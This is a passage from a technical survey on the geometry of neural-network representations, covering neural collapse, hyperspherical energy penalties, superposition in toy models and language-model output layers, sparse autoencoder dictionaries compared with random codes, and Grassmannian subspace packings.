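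Treating activations as free is easier to defend for deep networks than for shallow ones. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises theory that goes beyond this assumption. Certain regularised ResNets and transformers have global optima that are close to collapse and get closer as depth increases. However, when several layers are free, arrangements that use fewer dimensions can have a lower loss than full collapse. In shallow ReLU networks, whether collapse occurs depends on the data, and collapse can occur alongside poor performance on new examples.

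Training rarely reaches the minimum either. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found several settings in which stronger collapse on training data coincided with worse test performance.

Unequal class sizes change the optimum. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes minority collapse in a model with free activations, where half the classes are common and half are rare. Past a certain imbalance, the weight vectors of the rare classes all point in the same direction, so the smallest angle between weight vectors is zero. One remedy, used in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), is to fix the weights as a simplex before training. The activations then collapse onto it even when class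 sizes are unequal, but the designer has chosen the good geometry instead of leaving training to find it.

Language models violate nearly all of these assumptions. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token, but some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can have different continuations, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models on children's stories, with 29,233 tokens as classes and 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They studied the class means, which are the mean activations for each next token. In larger models, examples of a class were closer together relative to the distances between classes, and the distances between class means varied less. But the cosines between the means varied more, moving away from a simplex, and the weight vectors did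 not line up with the means.

Wu and Papyan interpret the more even distances as progress towards a uniform distribution on the sphere. Random directions are also uniformly distributed, and in 1,024 dimensions nearly all distances between them are within 5% of √2. A trend towards uniformity is therefore consistent with an arrangement no better than random. Still, uniformity appears related to performance. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, it accounted for 49% of the variance in validation loss, compared with 22% for equality of angles.

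### Training with a sphere-energy penalty

Networks can also be trained explicitly to spread their vectors apart. In *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018) added the sphere problem's inverse-power energy to the loss, computing it on weight vectors rescaled to length 1. They applied it to the class vectors in the output layer, the neurons in the hidden layers, or both. One variant for hidden layers includes the negative of every vector in the energy, so that opposite vectors repel as strongly as identical ones. This turns the spherical-code problem into a line-packing problem.

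On CIFAR-100, a nine-layer network had a test error of 28.13% without the penalty, 26.85% with the penalty on the output layer alone, and 26.16% with it on all layers. Using the line-packing variant in the hidden layers reduced the error to 25.61%. The gain was largest in the narrowest network, where the error fell from 47.72% to 36.84%. The gain was small on ImageNet, where ResNet-18's error fell from 32.95% to 32.50%.

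The penalty also helps prevent minority collapse. Liu and colleagues removed 98% of the training images of the digit 0 from MNIST and used a two-dimensional last layer. Without the penalty, the network largely ignored the 0, and the weight vector for 0 pointed towards another digit's. With the penalty, the 0 had its own direction and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98%.

None of this requires an optimal arrangement. The basic penalty with exponents of 0, 1 and 2 gave CIFAR-100 errors between 26.16% and 27.15%, all lower than without the penalty. Exact minima are also hard to reach in practice. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that direct minimisation becomes difficult in high dimensions, and that projecting the vectors into fewer dimensions first gave better results.

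In *Keep your distance*, Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025) gave each of 200 image classes a vector on the sphere and tested how well a network could classify images with those vectors as targets. One method pushed every vector away from its nearest neighbour, and another minimised an energy that falls off as a Gaussian. The table gives the smallest angle between vectors, which measures packing, and the test accuracy for each method.

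| Dimensions | Random vectors | Nearest-neighbour method | Gaussian energy | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 59° | 84°, 42.6% | 70°, 43.9% | below 90° |
| 100 | about 68° | 87°, 43.0% | 90°, 42.7% | 90° |
| 200 | about 74° | 89°, 43.3% | 90°, 34.5% | 90.3° |

In 50 dimensions, the vectors with the much smaller minimum angle gave higher accuracy. In 200 dimensions, the Gaussian energy produced typical angles of about 90.3 degrees, matching the regular simplex of 200 vectors that appears in neural collapse. Accuracy was nine points lower than with the other method. Geometry alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the two methods' minimum angles differ by only about one degree.

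Their translation experiments support the same conclusion. Keeping the token vectors on the sphere during training raised the Romanian-to-English BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 31.4 to 32.2. Adding a penalty that increased the smallest angle between the vectors from 0.06 to 25 degrees raised the score by only another 0.2.

Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a language model with 131,072 token vectors on a sphere in 16 dimensions, where crowding makes tokens hard to tell apart. The model's training can include one penalty that makes the distribution of vectors uniform and another that pushes close neighbours apart. A uniform distribution alone would leave some tokens crowded, since the closest pair among that many random vectors is only about 15 degrees apart.

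## Thousands of features in toy models and language-model output layers

A language model's output layer holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, in a space of roughly 500 to 10,000 dimensions. Nobody knows the best spherical code or line packing for sets this large, so researchers have compared average overlaps with the Welch bound, both in language models and in toy models with thousands of features. Random vectors almost reach that bound too, so the average is a poor test of whether training has found a good arrangement.

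### 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions

Random vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. The least possible value for n vectors is (n − d)/(n − 1) times that, or (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the two differ by only 2%.

| Measure | All overlaps equal, at the Welch bound | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | 0.00098 | 0.00100 |
| Mean absolute overlap | 0.031 | 0.025 |
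| Standard deviation of absolute overlaps | 0 | 0.019 |
| Largest absolute overlap | 0.031 | about 0.19 |

The mean absolute overlap is lower for random vectors, because many of their overlaps are close to zero. Only the last two rows show that the random arrangement is worse.

The middle column is only an ideal, because an equiangular tight frame of this size would require √(1,000 × 49,999/49,000) ≈ 31.94 to be an integer. But sets almost as good exist in nearby dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, a construction from Kerdock's error-correcting codes gives 525,312 unit vectors whose overlaps are all 0 or ±1/32 (about ±0.031).

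Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, describe another construction that, for any fixed k, fits d^k vectors into d dimensions with a largest overlap of order 1/√d. Direct random constructions only achieve order √(log d/d). Every entry of their vectors is plus or minus 1/√d, with signs that come from a polynomial over a finite field. The inner product of two vectors is then proportional to a sum of signs, and a theorem of Weil bounds the size of that sum. In 512 dimensions, this gives 262,144 vectors with no overlap above 0.088. Any 50,000 of them would take up only about half of a 1,000-dimensional space, and their largest overlap would still be less than half that of 50,000 random vectors using all 1,000 dimensions.

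### Toy models with unequal features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Feature frequencies fell with rank, either exponentially, as a power law, or linearly, and inputs had one active feature on average.

Weight decay controlled the degree of superposition. With ordinary decay, the models represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. With negative decay, which pulls every vector's length towards 1, they represented all the features. Because the optimiser helped to produce this strong superposition, the result doesn't show that the loss alone would have produced it.

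With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for all three frequency patterns, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 (exponential), 1.0 ± 0.1 (power law) and 0.89 ± 0.05 (linear). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the squared overlaps between vectors, which also fall as 1/d. Squared overlaps between random vectors fall at the same rate, so the scaling of the loss is not evidence of good packing.

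The lengths of the vectors, which clustered on either side of 1, give more specific evidence. More common features tended to have vectors longer than 1, and Liu and colleagues call these features strongly represented. About d²/2 features were strongly represented, as long as there were that many features in total. That number is close to d(d + 1)/2, the maximum for an equiangular tight frame, and the mean squared overlap of the strongly represented vectors was close to the Welch bound, the minimum possible. But for 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, that minimum is 0.0090, compared with 0.0100 for random vectors, and the difference is hard to see on a plot spanning a factor of ten in width. The count is also only suggestive, because frames that reach the maximum are so rare.

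The best evidence is the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is zero for an equiangular tight frame and about 0.36/d for random vectors. In most of the smaller models, which had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the strongly represented features had a much lower variance than random vectors. The difference was clearest when features were about equally common. At these sizes, becoming a tight frame would lower the mean squared overlap by only about 10%, so a much larger fall in variance means that the overlaps became more equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the vectors are much closer to an equiangular tight frame than their random starting points were, though they do not form a perfect one.

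This applies only to the common features. The rarer ones overlapped more than random vectors would, and in some models their mean squared overlap was close to 1, so they lay on nearly the same line. Measured by coherence, the whole model is then far worse than random, but it can still have a low loss because the overlapping features are seldom active. When feature frequencies fell steeply with rank, even the strongly represented features had more variable overlaps than random vectors, probably because giving the most common features extra room lowers the loss.

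### Ten thousand equal features

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) removes the unequal frequencies and the weight decay. Its main models have 10,000 equally common features, start from random unit vectors and train for 30,000 steps. The number of active features varies between inputs and averages E.

In narrow models, some features were represented by vectors of length near 1, while the vectors of the others shrank almost to zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished the features. The number of represented features grew with the width until it reached all 10,000. It always exceeded the number of dimensions, so there was superposition both before and after every feature was represented.

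The transition comes from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, about 4E/(3n) per feature with the values used here. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. When every feature is represented, the average loss per feature is approximately

(2E²/(3nd)) ln(n/E)

When E of n features are active, representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of order E ln(n/E). This is about twice the width at which the two losses are equal, because each added feature also interferes with all the others. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 265 dimensions. The trained models represented every feature by 350 dimensions.

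In the theory behind these formulas, Guo and colleagues replace the interference at each output with Gaussian noise. They set the noise's variance using the smallest possible mean squared overlap, and they use nothing else about how the features are arranged. The theory still predicts how many features a model represents and what its loss is, though it is slightly too high after the transition.

They compared two restricted models to see how much it helps to train the directions. In one, all vectors had the same length but their directions could change. In the other, the directions stayed at their random starting values, and training adjusted only one shared length and one shared bias. The trained directions reached the minimum mean squared overlap, so they formed a nearly tight frame. Training therefore improves on random vectors, but there is little to gain. If the loss is proportional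 to the noise variance, as in the theory, frozen random directions should give a loss about 4% higher at 350 dimensions and 11% higher at 1,000.

Training also made the noise lopsided. Because only positive interference passes through the ReLU, the noise in trained models had fewer large positive values than a Gaussian with the same variance. This effect weakened as the number of features per dimension grew.

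Nearly Gaussian noise doesn't prove that the vectors are arranged at random. Guo and colleagues reconstructed the noise by adding up ten overlaps, each multiplied by a random feature value, and such a sum looks roughly Gaussian even if all the overlaps have the same size. The sum's excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, would be about −0.12 for equal overlaps with balanced signs and +0.24 for random vectors. The histogram of a sum is therefore a much weaker test than the variance of individual absolute overlaps.

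The number of active features may also explain why Liu and colleagues' frequent features had such even overlaps. With about one active feature per input, most interference comes from a single overlap, and a negative bias can cancel it most efficiently when all overlaps are equally large. With 50 active features, each output receives a sum of many overlaps, so the loss depends mainly on their mean square. Every tight frame minimises this mean square, and random vectors nearly do.

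The two studies disagree about vector length. In both, more common features took up more of the space. Liu and colleagues found that these features had longer vectors, but when Guo and colleagues made features mildly unequal in frequency, the more common ones had slightly shorter vectors. The studies' different treatment of weight decay could explain this. A length above 1 is therefore not a general sign that a feature is well represented.

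### Output matrices of language models

Liu and colleagues also measured the output matrices of four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million parameters | 66 billion |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 72 billion |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
| Pythia | 70 million | 12 billion |

They rescaled every token vector to length 1 and averaged the squared overlaps over all pairs. The averages fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were so noisy that they did not fit a line. No token vector had shrunk to zero, so all of these models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions.

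They fitted the loss as C/d^a plus a constant, with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are near the value of 1 that the toy models predict, which supports the idea that crowding in the output layer limits performance, but neither depends on how well the vectors are packed.

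Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as having observed features of equiangular tight frames in the weights of models such as GPT-2. The averages can't support that, because the minimum is too close to the random value. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00128 and the random value is 0.00130. An exact equiangular tight frame of that size is also impossible, because it fails the same integer condition as before. The gap between the minimum and the random value is widest for the largest OPT model, with about 50,000 tokens in 9,216 dimensions, and is still only 18%. The study compares variances, which could have settled the question, only for the toy models.

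Token vectors may also be less evenly spread than random ones because, as Liu and colleagues point out, shared contexts pull them together. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like". Even a small pull can greatly increase the mean squared overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.03 adds 0.0009, almost doubling the random value of 0.001.

Some language models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them, while others learn two. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that nearly all the models whose token vectors were furthest from orthogonal used a single matrix, and suggests that serving both purposes works against a nearly orthogonal arrangement. GPT-2 and OPT use one matrix, Pythia uses two, and Qwen2.5 changes from one to two as the models get larger. Comparing these families by width therefore mixes the effect of width with the effect of sharing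 a matrix. The lower limit on average interference still applies when features are written and read with different vectors, because it requires only that each feature's own readout is 1 and that the matrix of all readouts has rank at most d, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes.

### What a network would gain from a better code

The largest overlap matters most if the network must work for every possible combination of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask how many on-or-off features can be active at once before the readout misidentifies some combination of them.

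For an equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 vectors, they prove that the largest number of active features the readout can always identify is 1/μ rounded up, then halved and rounded down, where μ is the coherence. This number is of order √d. Fifty such vectors in 25 dimensions have a coherence of 1/7, so the readout can identify any three active features. The ReLU's tolerance of negative overlaps does not help with these frames, because every vector, except possibly one, has roughly as many positive overlaps as negative ones.

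For random vectors, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee a number of order √(d/log n). Their upper limit for random vectors is also of order √d, so the theorems alone don't prove that random vectors are worse. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the guaranteed number is 1 and the upper limit is 107.

Their exact criterion gives a closer estimate. For four active features, the absolute values of each vector's four largest positive and three largest negative overlaps must sum to less than 1. This sum is nearly 0.9 for a typical random vector and probably exceeds 1 for a few of the 50,000 vectors. Random vectors can therefore handle any three active features, or at best any four. With the Kerdock vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the sum for sixteen active features is at most 31/32, so any sixteen will work. A better code would therefore let the network handle at least four times as many active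 features in the worst case.

Typical inputs are much easier than the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the active features are chosen at random, a nearly tight frame with low coherence can identify on the order of d/log n active features with high probability. One of their examples correctly identifies six active features with 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, twice the number guaranteed in every case. The d/log n result is essentially the same relation between width and number of active features that Guo and colleagues found at their transition.

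Random vectors do well on such inputs. With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions and ten randomly chosen active features, the interference at each output has a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations away, so all 50,000 outputs are correct on about 99% of inputs. With the Kerdock vectors, the outputs are always correct for up to sixteen active features, which is less than twice as many. With 50 active features, the standard deviation would be 0.224 for random vectors and 0.221 for a tight frame, too large in both cases to identify all the features reliably.

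A loss that penalises large overlaps more heavily should favour good codes more strongly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyse an autoencoder that raises each output to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. With a cubic readout and very rare features, the loss depends on the sixth power of each overlap. They measure how far a model can reduce the loss below that of a model that always outputs zero. In suitable units, this reduction cannot exceed the number of independent cubic terms in d variables, about d³/6. Putting d³ random vectors into the same formula gives about d³/16. Even with this heavier penalty, a perfect arrangement could achieve at most 2.7 times the reduction that random vectors give.

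Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use their finite-field code to prove that a low loss is possible. They list as an open question whether gradient descent converges to anything so structured, though they write that this "does not seem likely".

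## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries against random codes

Features in the hidden layers of a language model are harder to compare with an optimum than toy features or token vectors, because nobody knows their vectors or how many features there are. Researchers usually estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

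A sparse autoencoder does the reverse of the toy autoencoder. It turns an activation vector a with d entries into a longer list z of n numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds a from that list:

z = ReLU(Va + c), a′ = Wz + b

Training minimises the squared difference between a and a′ while keeping z sparse. Some versions penalise the sum of the entries of z, and TopK autoencoders set all but the k largest entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. The columns of the decoder matrix W, one per latent, form the dictionary.

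If every activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, a dictionary of those vectors can reconstruct activations well from few latents. Researchers therefore treat the columns of W as estimates of the model's feature vectors. The columns' lengths are arbitrary because a longer column with a proportionally smaller latent gives the same reconstruction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the number of columns, n, so n is not evidence about the model.

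### Leverage and distance from the floor

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó compared released dictionaries with random codes, meaning the same number of independent random vectors in the same dimension. They asked how much interference remains when each feature has the best linear readout, which may differ from the feature vector.

A readout g for feature i has to give 1 when it meets wᵢ, and its interference is the sum of ⟨g, wⱼ⟩² over all other features. Let F be the sum of the outer products of all n vectors, as before. Including feature i, the sum of squares is gᵀFg, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

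1 = ⟨g, wᵢ⟩² ≤ (gᵀFg)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

The last factor is again the leverage score ℓᵢ of feature i. The minimum interference for that feature is therefore 1/ℓᵢ − 1, which the readout g = F⁻¹wᵢ/ℓᵢ achieves. A feature with leverage score 1 can be read without interference, while one with leverage score 1/16 has interference of at least 15.

Because the leverages add up to d, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when all of them equal d/n, and its value is then n²/d. Total interference is therefore at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d, the same minimum as the Welch bound sets for squared overlaps. Borobia and colleagues call this limit, averaged over pairs, the floor. A code's ratio to the floor is

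R = (Σ 1/ℓᵢ − n) / (n(n − d)/d)

and the amount by which it exceeds the floor follows from an exact identity:

Σ 1/ℓᵢ − n²/d = Σ (ℓᵢ − d/n)² / ((d/n)² ℓᵢ)

Distance from the floor thus measures how uneven the leverages are, and the lowest leverages count most because ℓᵢ is in the denominator. In a plane, two vectors at 0 degrees and one at 90 have leverages of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so R is 1.33. Three vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle all have leverage 2/3, so R is 1. In a code with 16 vectors per dimension, R would be about 1.2 if one fifth of the dimensions held 37% of the vectors and the other dimensions held the rest, with the vectors evenly spread within each part.

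Random codes come very close to R = 1. Their vectors have no preferred direction, so F is close to a multiple of the identity, and its small irregularities average out over the d dimensions that contribute to each leverage. The relative spread of the leverages is only about √(2/n), so R is about 1 + 2/n. For 32,768 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, R is 0.006% above the floor. The same code would be 6.7% above the floor if the feature vectors themselves were used as readouts.

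Adapting the readouts to the code can also hide severe crowding. Suppose we shrink those 32,768 vectors almost to nothing along all but 100 dimensions, then rescale each to length 1. Their mean squared overlap is then about 1/100, more than twenty times the floor, but R is only about 1.02 because the best readouts amplify the shrunken dimensions. So a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the vectors are evenly spread, let alone well separated.

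### The released matrices

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices after rescaling every column to length 1. Their introduction describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders, but their abstract and results table list only 24 sparse autoencoders. The other 16 are weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M itself, one from each layer, that carry the neurons' outputs to the rest of the network.

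| Vectors | Matrices | Vectors per dimension | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen autoencoders | 11 | 16 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Pythia-160m autoencoders | 3 | 5.3–85.3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SmolLM2-135M autoencoders | 10 | 64 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| LFM2.5-350M weights | 16 | 4.5 | 1.0083 and above |
| Autoencoders on a randomly initialised SmolLM2 (not among the 40) | 10 | 64 | 1.0038–1.0065 |
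| Matched random codes | 7 | 4.5–85.3 | 1.0000–1.0005 |

All 40 matrices have a higher ratio than a random code of the same shape. By this measure, a random code is better arranged for linear readout than any of the dictionaries.

The ratio depends more on the layer than on the dictionary width. In the Qwen models, dictionaries from the middle layers are furthest from the floor. The highest ratio, 1.2018, comes from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.0178 at layer 30. The other models show no such clear pattern.

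An autoencoder might produce uneven leverage on any data, whatever the model had learned. This can be tested with two sets of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had released. It trained autoencoders with the same recipe on ten layers of SmolLM2 and on the same ten layers of a randomly initialised copy. In every layer, the dictionary from the trained model had the higher ratio. The average excess over the floor was 0.048 for the trained model and 0.006 for the random copy, so most of it depends on what the model learned. But in layer 3 the excess was 0.0105 for the trained model and 0.0045 for the random copy, so fitting an autoencoder can account for a large share where the total is small. Borobia and colleagues know of no other model with such a pair of dictionary sets.

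Low leverage also limits how many features can be active at once. If ℓᵢ is small, the other vectors can reproduce wᵢ with small coefficients, so some combinations of other features are hard to distinguish from feature i. Borobia and colleagues derive a number of active features at which a linear rule with a threshold must misjudge feature i in at least one case. For a random code this number is roughly √d, and for each of the 40 matrices it is between 4 and 40 lower than for the matching random code. This is a worst-case result. It is computed from the same leverages as R, so it isn't independent evidence of the excess.

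### Squared error and fourth powers in small networks

Borobia and colleagues also released 400 small networks, training some to minimise squared error and others to minimise the fourth power of the error. Each network has d neurons and either 2d or 4d inputs, which are rarely active, and it has to output the ReLU of every input. The feature vectors are the columns of the first weight matrix, and in 150 of the networks they kept their random starting values.

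The table gives R for networks with 2d inputs, each active 1% of the time.

| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

The untrained networks follow the 1 + 2/n rule. The very high ratios under squared error come mainly from differences in vector length, which these measurements did not remove. In one set of networks with 50 neurons, leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994. If half of 100 features had a leverage of 0.98 and the other half 0.02, R would be 24.5. Such a network would give 50 features nearly a dimension each and leave the other 50 almost unrepresented, much as the toy autoencoder drops features when they are common.

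The exponent probably matters because ignoring a feature causes one large error whenever that feature is active, while representing every feature causes many small errors. Raising errors to the fourth power gives the large error far more weight relative to the small ones. Sparse autoencoders also minimise squared error, but this result can't explain the excess in the released dictionaries, because rescaling their columns removed all differences in length.

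The fourth-power networks also beat random codes on a stricter test, which required a linear rule to always detect any feature. With 200 neurons, this was possible with up to about eight features active, compared with six for untrained networks and one for networks trained on squared error. Training only the output weights on top of random feature vectors brought no improvement, so the gain came from moving the feature vectors. The exact limit on active features was 42% higher than for random codes with 50 neurons, but the advantage shrank to 18% with 400. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training.

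### Evidence that related features crowd together

The excess in the released dictionaries could reflect the model's own geometry. If a model represents many related features in a few dimensions and has fewer features per dimension elsewhere, even a perfect dictionary would have uneven leverage.

The 16 matrices from LFM2.5 are the most direct evidence for this, because they contain the model's own weights rather than an autoencoder's. Their ratios include 1.0083 in layer 14 and 1.0605 in layer 4, compared with at most 1.0005 for random codes. But each column belongs to a neuron, and one neuron can respond to several features, so these matrices don't give the feature vectors.

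*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found crowding in the dictionaries of a language model. Features related to mathematics and code occupied a separate region. The vectors as a whole favoured some directions, with eigenvalues that followed a power law that was steepest in the middle layers. The Qwen dictionaries are also furthest from the floor in the middle layers, although R responds only weakly when vectors favour some directions. The paper does not explain why the structure forms.

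Image models show similar crowding. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images. They compared its dictionary with random vectors and with a computed approximation to an optimal line packing. The dictionary started out random and moved away from the optimal packing during training, as more pairs of vectors developed large overlaps and the vectors became concentrated in fewer dimensions.

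The crowding was partly related to function. For each of three tasks (classification, segmentation and depth estimation), the 100 most important vectors overlapped more with each other than randomly chosen vectors did. The 50 most important vectors for segmentation all responded to the edges of objects.

Some pairs of vectors were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Fel and colleagues count these pairs as departures from an optimal packing, which is correct if the aim is to pack lines. But the latents are never negative, so opposite vectors are a good arrangement for two features that rarely occur together. Part of the departure therefore comes from comparing the dictionary with the wrong optimum.

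Co-occurrence explains little of the crowding. The correlation between how often two latents were active together and the inner product of their vectors was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. A positive correlation can also arise without crowding. In the toy model, features that were active together had nearly perpendicular vectors, while opposite vectors represented features from different sets, so inner products were higher for features that occurred together.

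### Evidence that the dictionary distorts the picture

The comparison with a randomly initialised model shows that the excess depends on learned structure. The model's features could still be more evenly spread than the dictionary's vectors, because an autoencoder may exaggerate the structure it finds.

Fel and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder that minimises squared error reduces that error most by placing extra vectors where the variance is high. Random networks may lack those strongly preferred directions, in which case their dictionaries would stay near the floor. Fel and colleagues' autoencoder also required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Such averages share whatever the activations have in common, which could increase the overlaps even if the features are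 not crowded.

An autoencoder can also split one feature of the model into several latents, and Shi and colleagues note that it may still score well on standard evaluations. Splitting greatly raises coherence, because the resulting vectors nearly coincide, but it may not show up in R. If every vector split into sixteen near copies, each leverage would fall to a sixteenth and R would hardly change. The ratio for the three Pythia dictionaries stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 while their width grew sixteenfold, from 4,084 to 65,536 vectors, but this doesn't rule out splitting. All three describe the same layer, so at most one can have the right number of features.

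The overlaps between a dictionary's columns also depend on how many latents are allowed to be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with known features. The columns overlapped least when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. With more or fewer, they became mixtures of correlated features. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, and the published settings for the dictionaries in the table are 50 or 64 active latents.

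The overlaps between a dictionary's vectors also depend partly on how its encoder chooses latents, even when the data are of the same kind. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the coherence of dictionaries learned from images by adding up the overlaps between one vector and several others. Among standard autoencoders, ReLU autoencoders had the most coherent dictionaries and TopK autoencoders the least. Dictionaries from a design based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, were more coherent than either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that such a dictionary can contain nearly parallel vectors as long as the same input doesn't activate both.

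Good reconstruction does not guarantee accurate vectors either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from their random starting values. When their reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the model's predictions were about as good as with fully trained ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better. Performance fell only modestly when the vectors were completely frozen. A dictionary that stays close to random vectors would also stay close to the floor. Two dictionaries could therefore reconstruct activations about equally well but have quite different values of R.

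The vectors also change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. The result of an exact comparison with a spherical code or a line packing would therefore depend partly on the seed.

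R may be more stable than the individual vectors, because it depends on how many vectors fall in each part of the space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. Their individual vectors did not reappear, but they were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared across training runs.

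This finding supports part of each explanation. The location of the crowded regions appears to be a property of the model, while the vectors chosen within them depend on the training run. Vectors crowded into a few dimensions tend to have low leverage, so unstable features could account for much of the excess. Recomputing R for the stable features alone would show how much. Where a model uses a whole subspace for one feature, the dictionary's vectors in that subspace are only an arbitrary way of spanning it, so the arrangement of the subspaces should be compared with an optimum instead.

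## What an optimal packing of subspaces is

If a network represents a feature by a plane or a larger subspace, a measure of how much two features interfere has to depend only on their subspaces. Inner products between individual vectors don't meet this requirement, because any two perpendicular unit vectors in a plane describe it equally well, and rotating them within the plane can change their inner products with vectors outside it.

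The Grassmannian is the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, and a Grassmannian packing is a set of N of these subspaces placed as far apart as possible. When k = 1, this is an optimal line packing. The problem extends line packing rather than the spherical-code problem because a subspace contains the negative of each of its vectors.

### Principal angles and distances

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between two vectors, one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to the pair that gave θ₁, and so on. The floor and wall of a room share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. In four dimensions, two planes can meet at a single point, and then neither angle is zero.

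To compute the angles, write an orthonormal basis of each subspace as the columns of a d × k matrix, A for one and B for the other. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The projection matrices P = AAᵀ and Q = BBᵀ send any vector to the nearest point in each subspace. They don't depend on the choice of basis, each has trace k, and

tr(PQ) = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ

This trace measures average interference. If one feature is active with a unit vector in a random direction of its subspace, that vector's projection onto the other subspace has an average squared length of tr(PQ)/k. For the direction that interferes most, the squared length is cos²θ₁.

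Each of these quantities has a matching distance. The chordal distance d_c counts all the angles:

d_c² = sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ = k − tr(PQ)

The spectral distance is sin θ₁, so it depends only on the smallest principal angle. *Radon-Hurwitz Grassmannian codes* (2024) studies packings that aim to make the smallest principal angle between any pair of subspaces as large as possible. Two planes with angles of 0 and 90 degrees have the same chordal distance as two planes with angles of 45 and 45 degrees, because d_c² is 1 in both cases, but their spectral distances are 0 and 0.71. In both cases, projecting a vector from one plane onto the other keeps half its squared length on average, but when the planes share a line, vectors along that line keep all of it.

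The best packing can depend on which distance is used. The geodesic distance is √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), and Conway and colleagues found that the best three planes in four dimensions have principal angles of 60 and 60 degrees by chordal distance, but 30 and 90 by geodesic distance. They prefer the chordal distance, partly because its square is differentiable everywhere, which makes it easier to optimise. *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007) also considers the Fubini–Study distance, which reaches its maximum when any principal angle is 90 degrees. *Grassmannian Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses "chordal distance" for a formula with half-angles, so published values are not always comparable.

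### The simplex and orthoplex bounds

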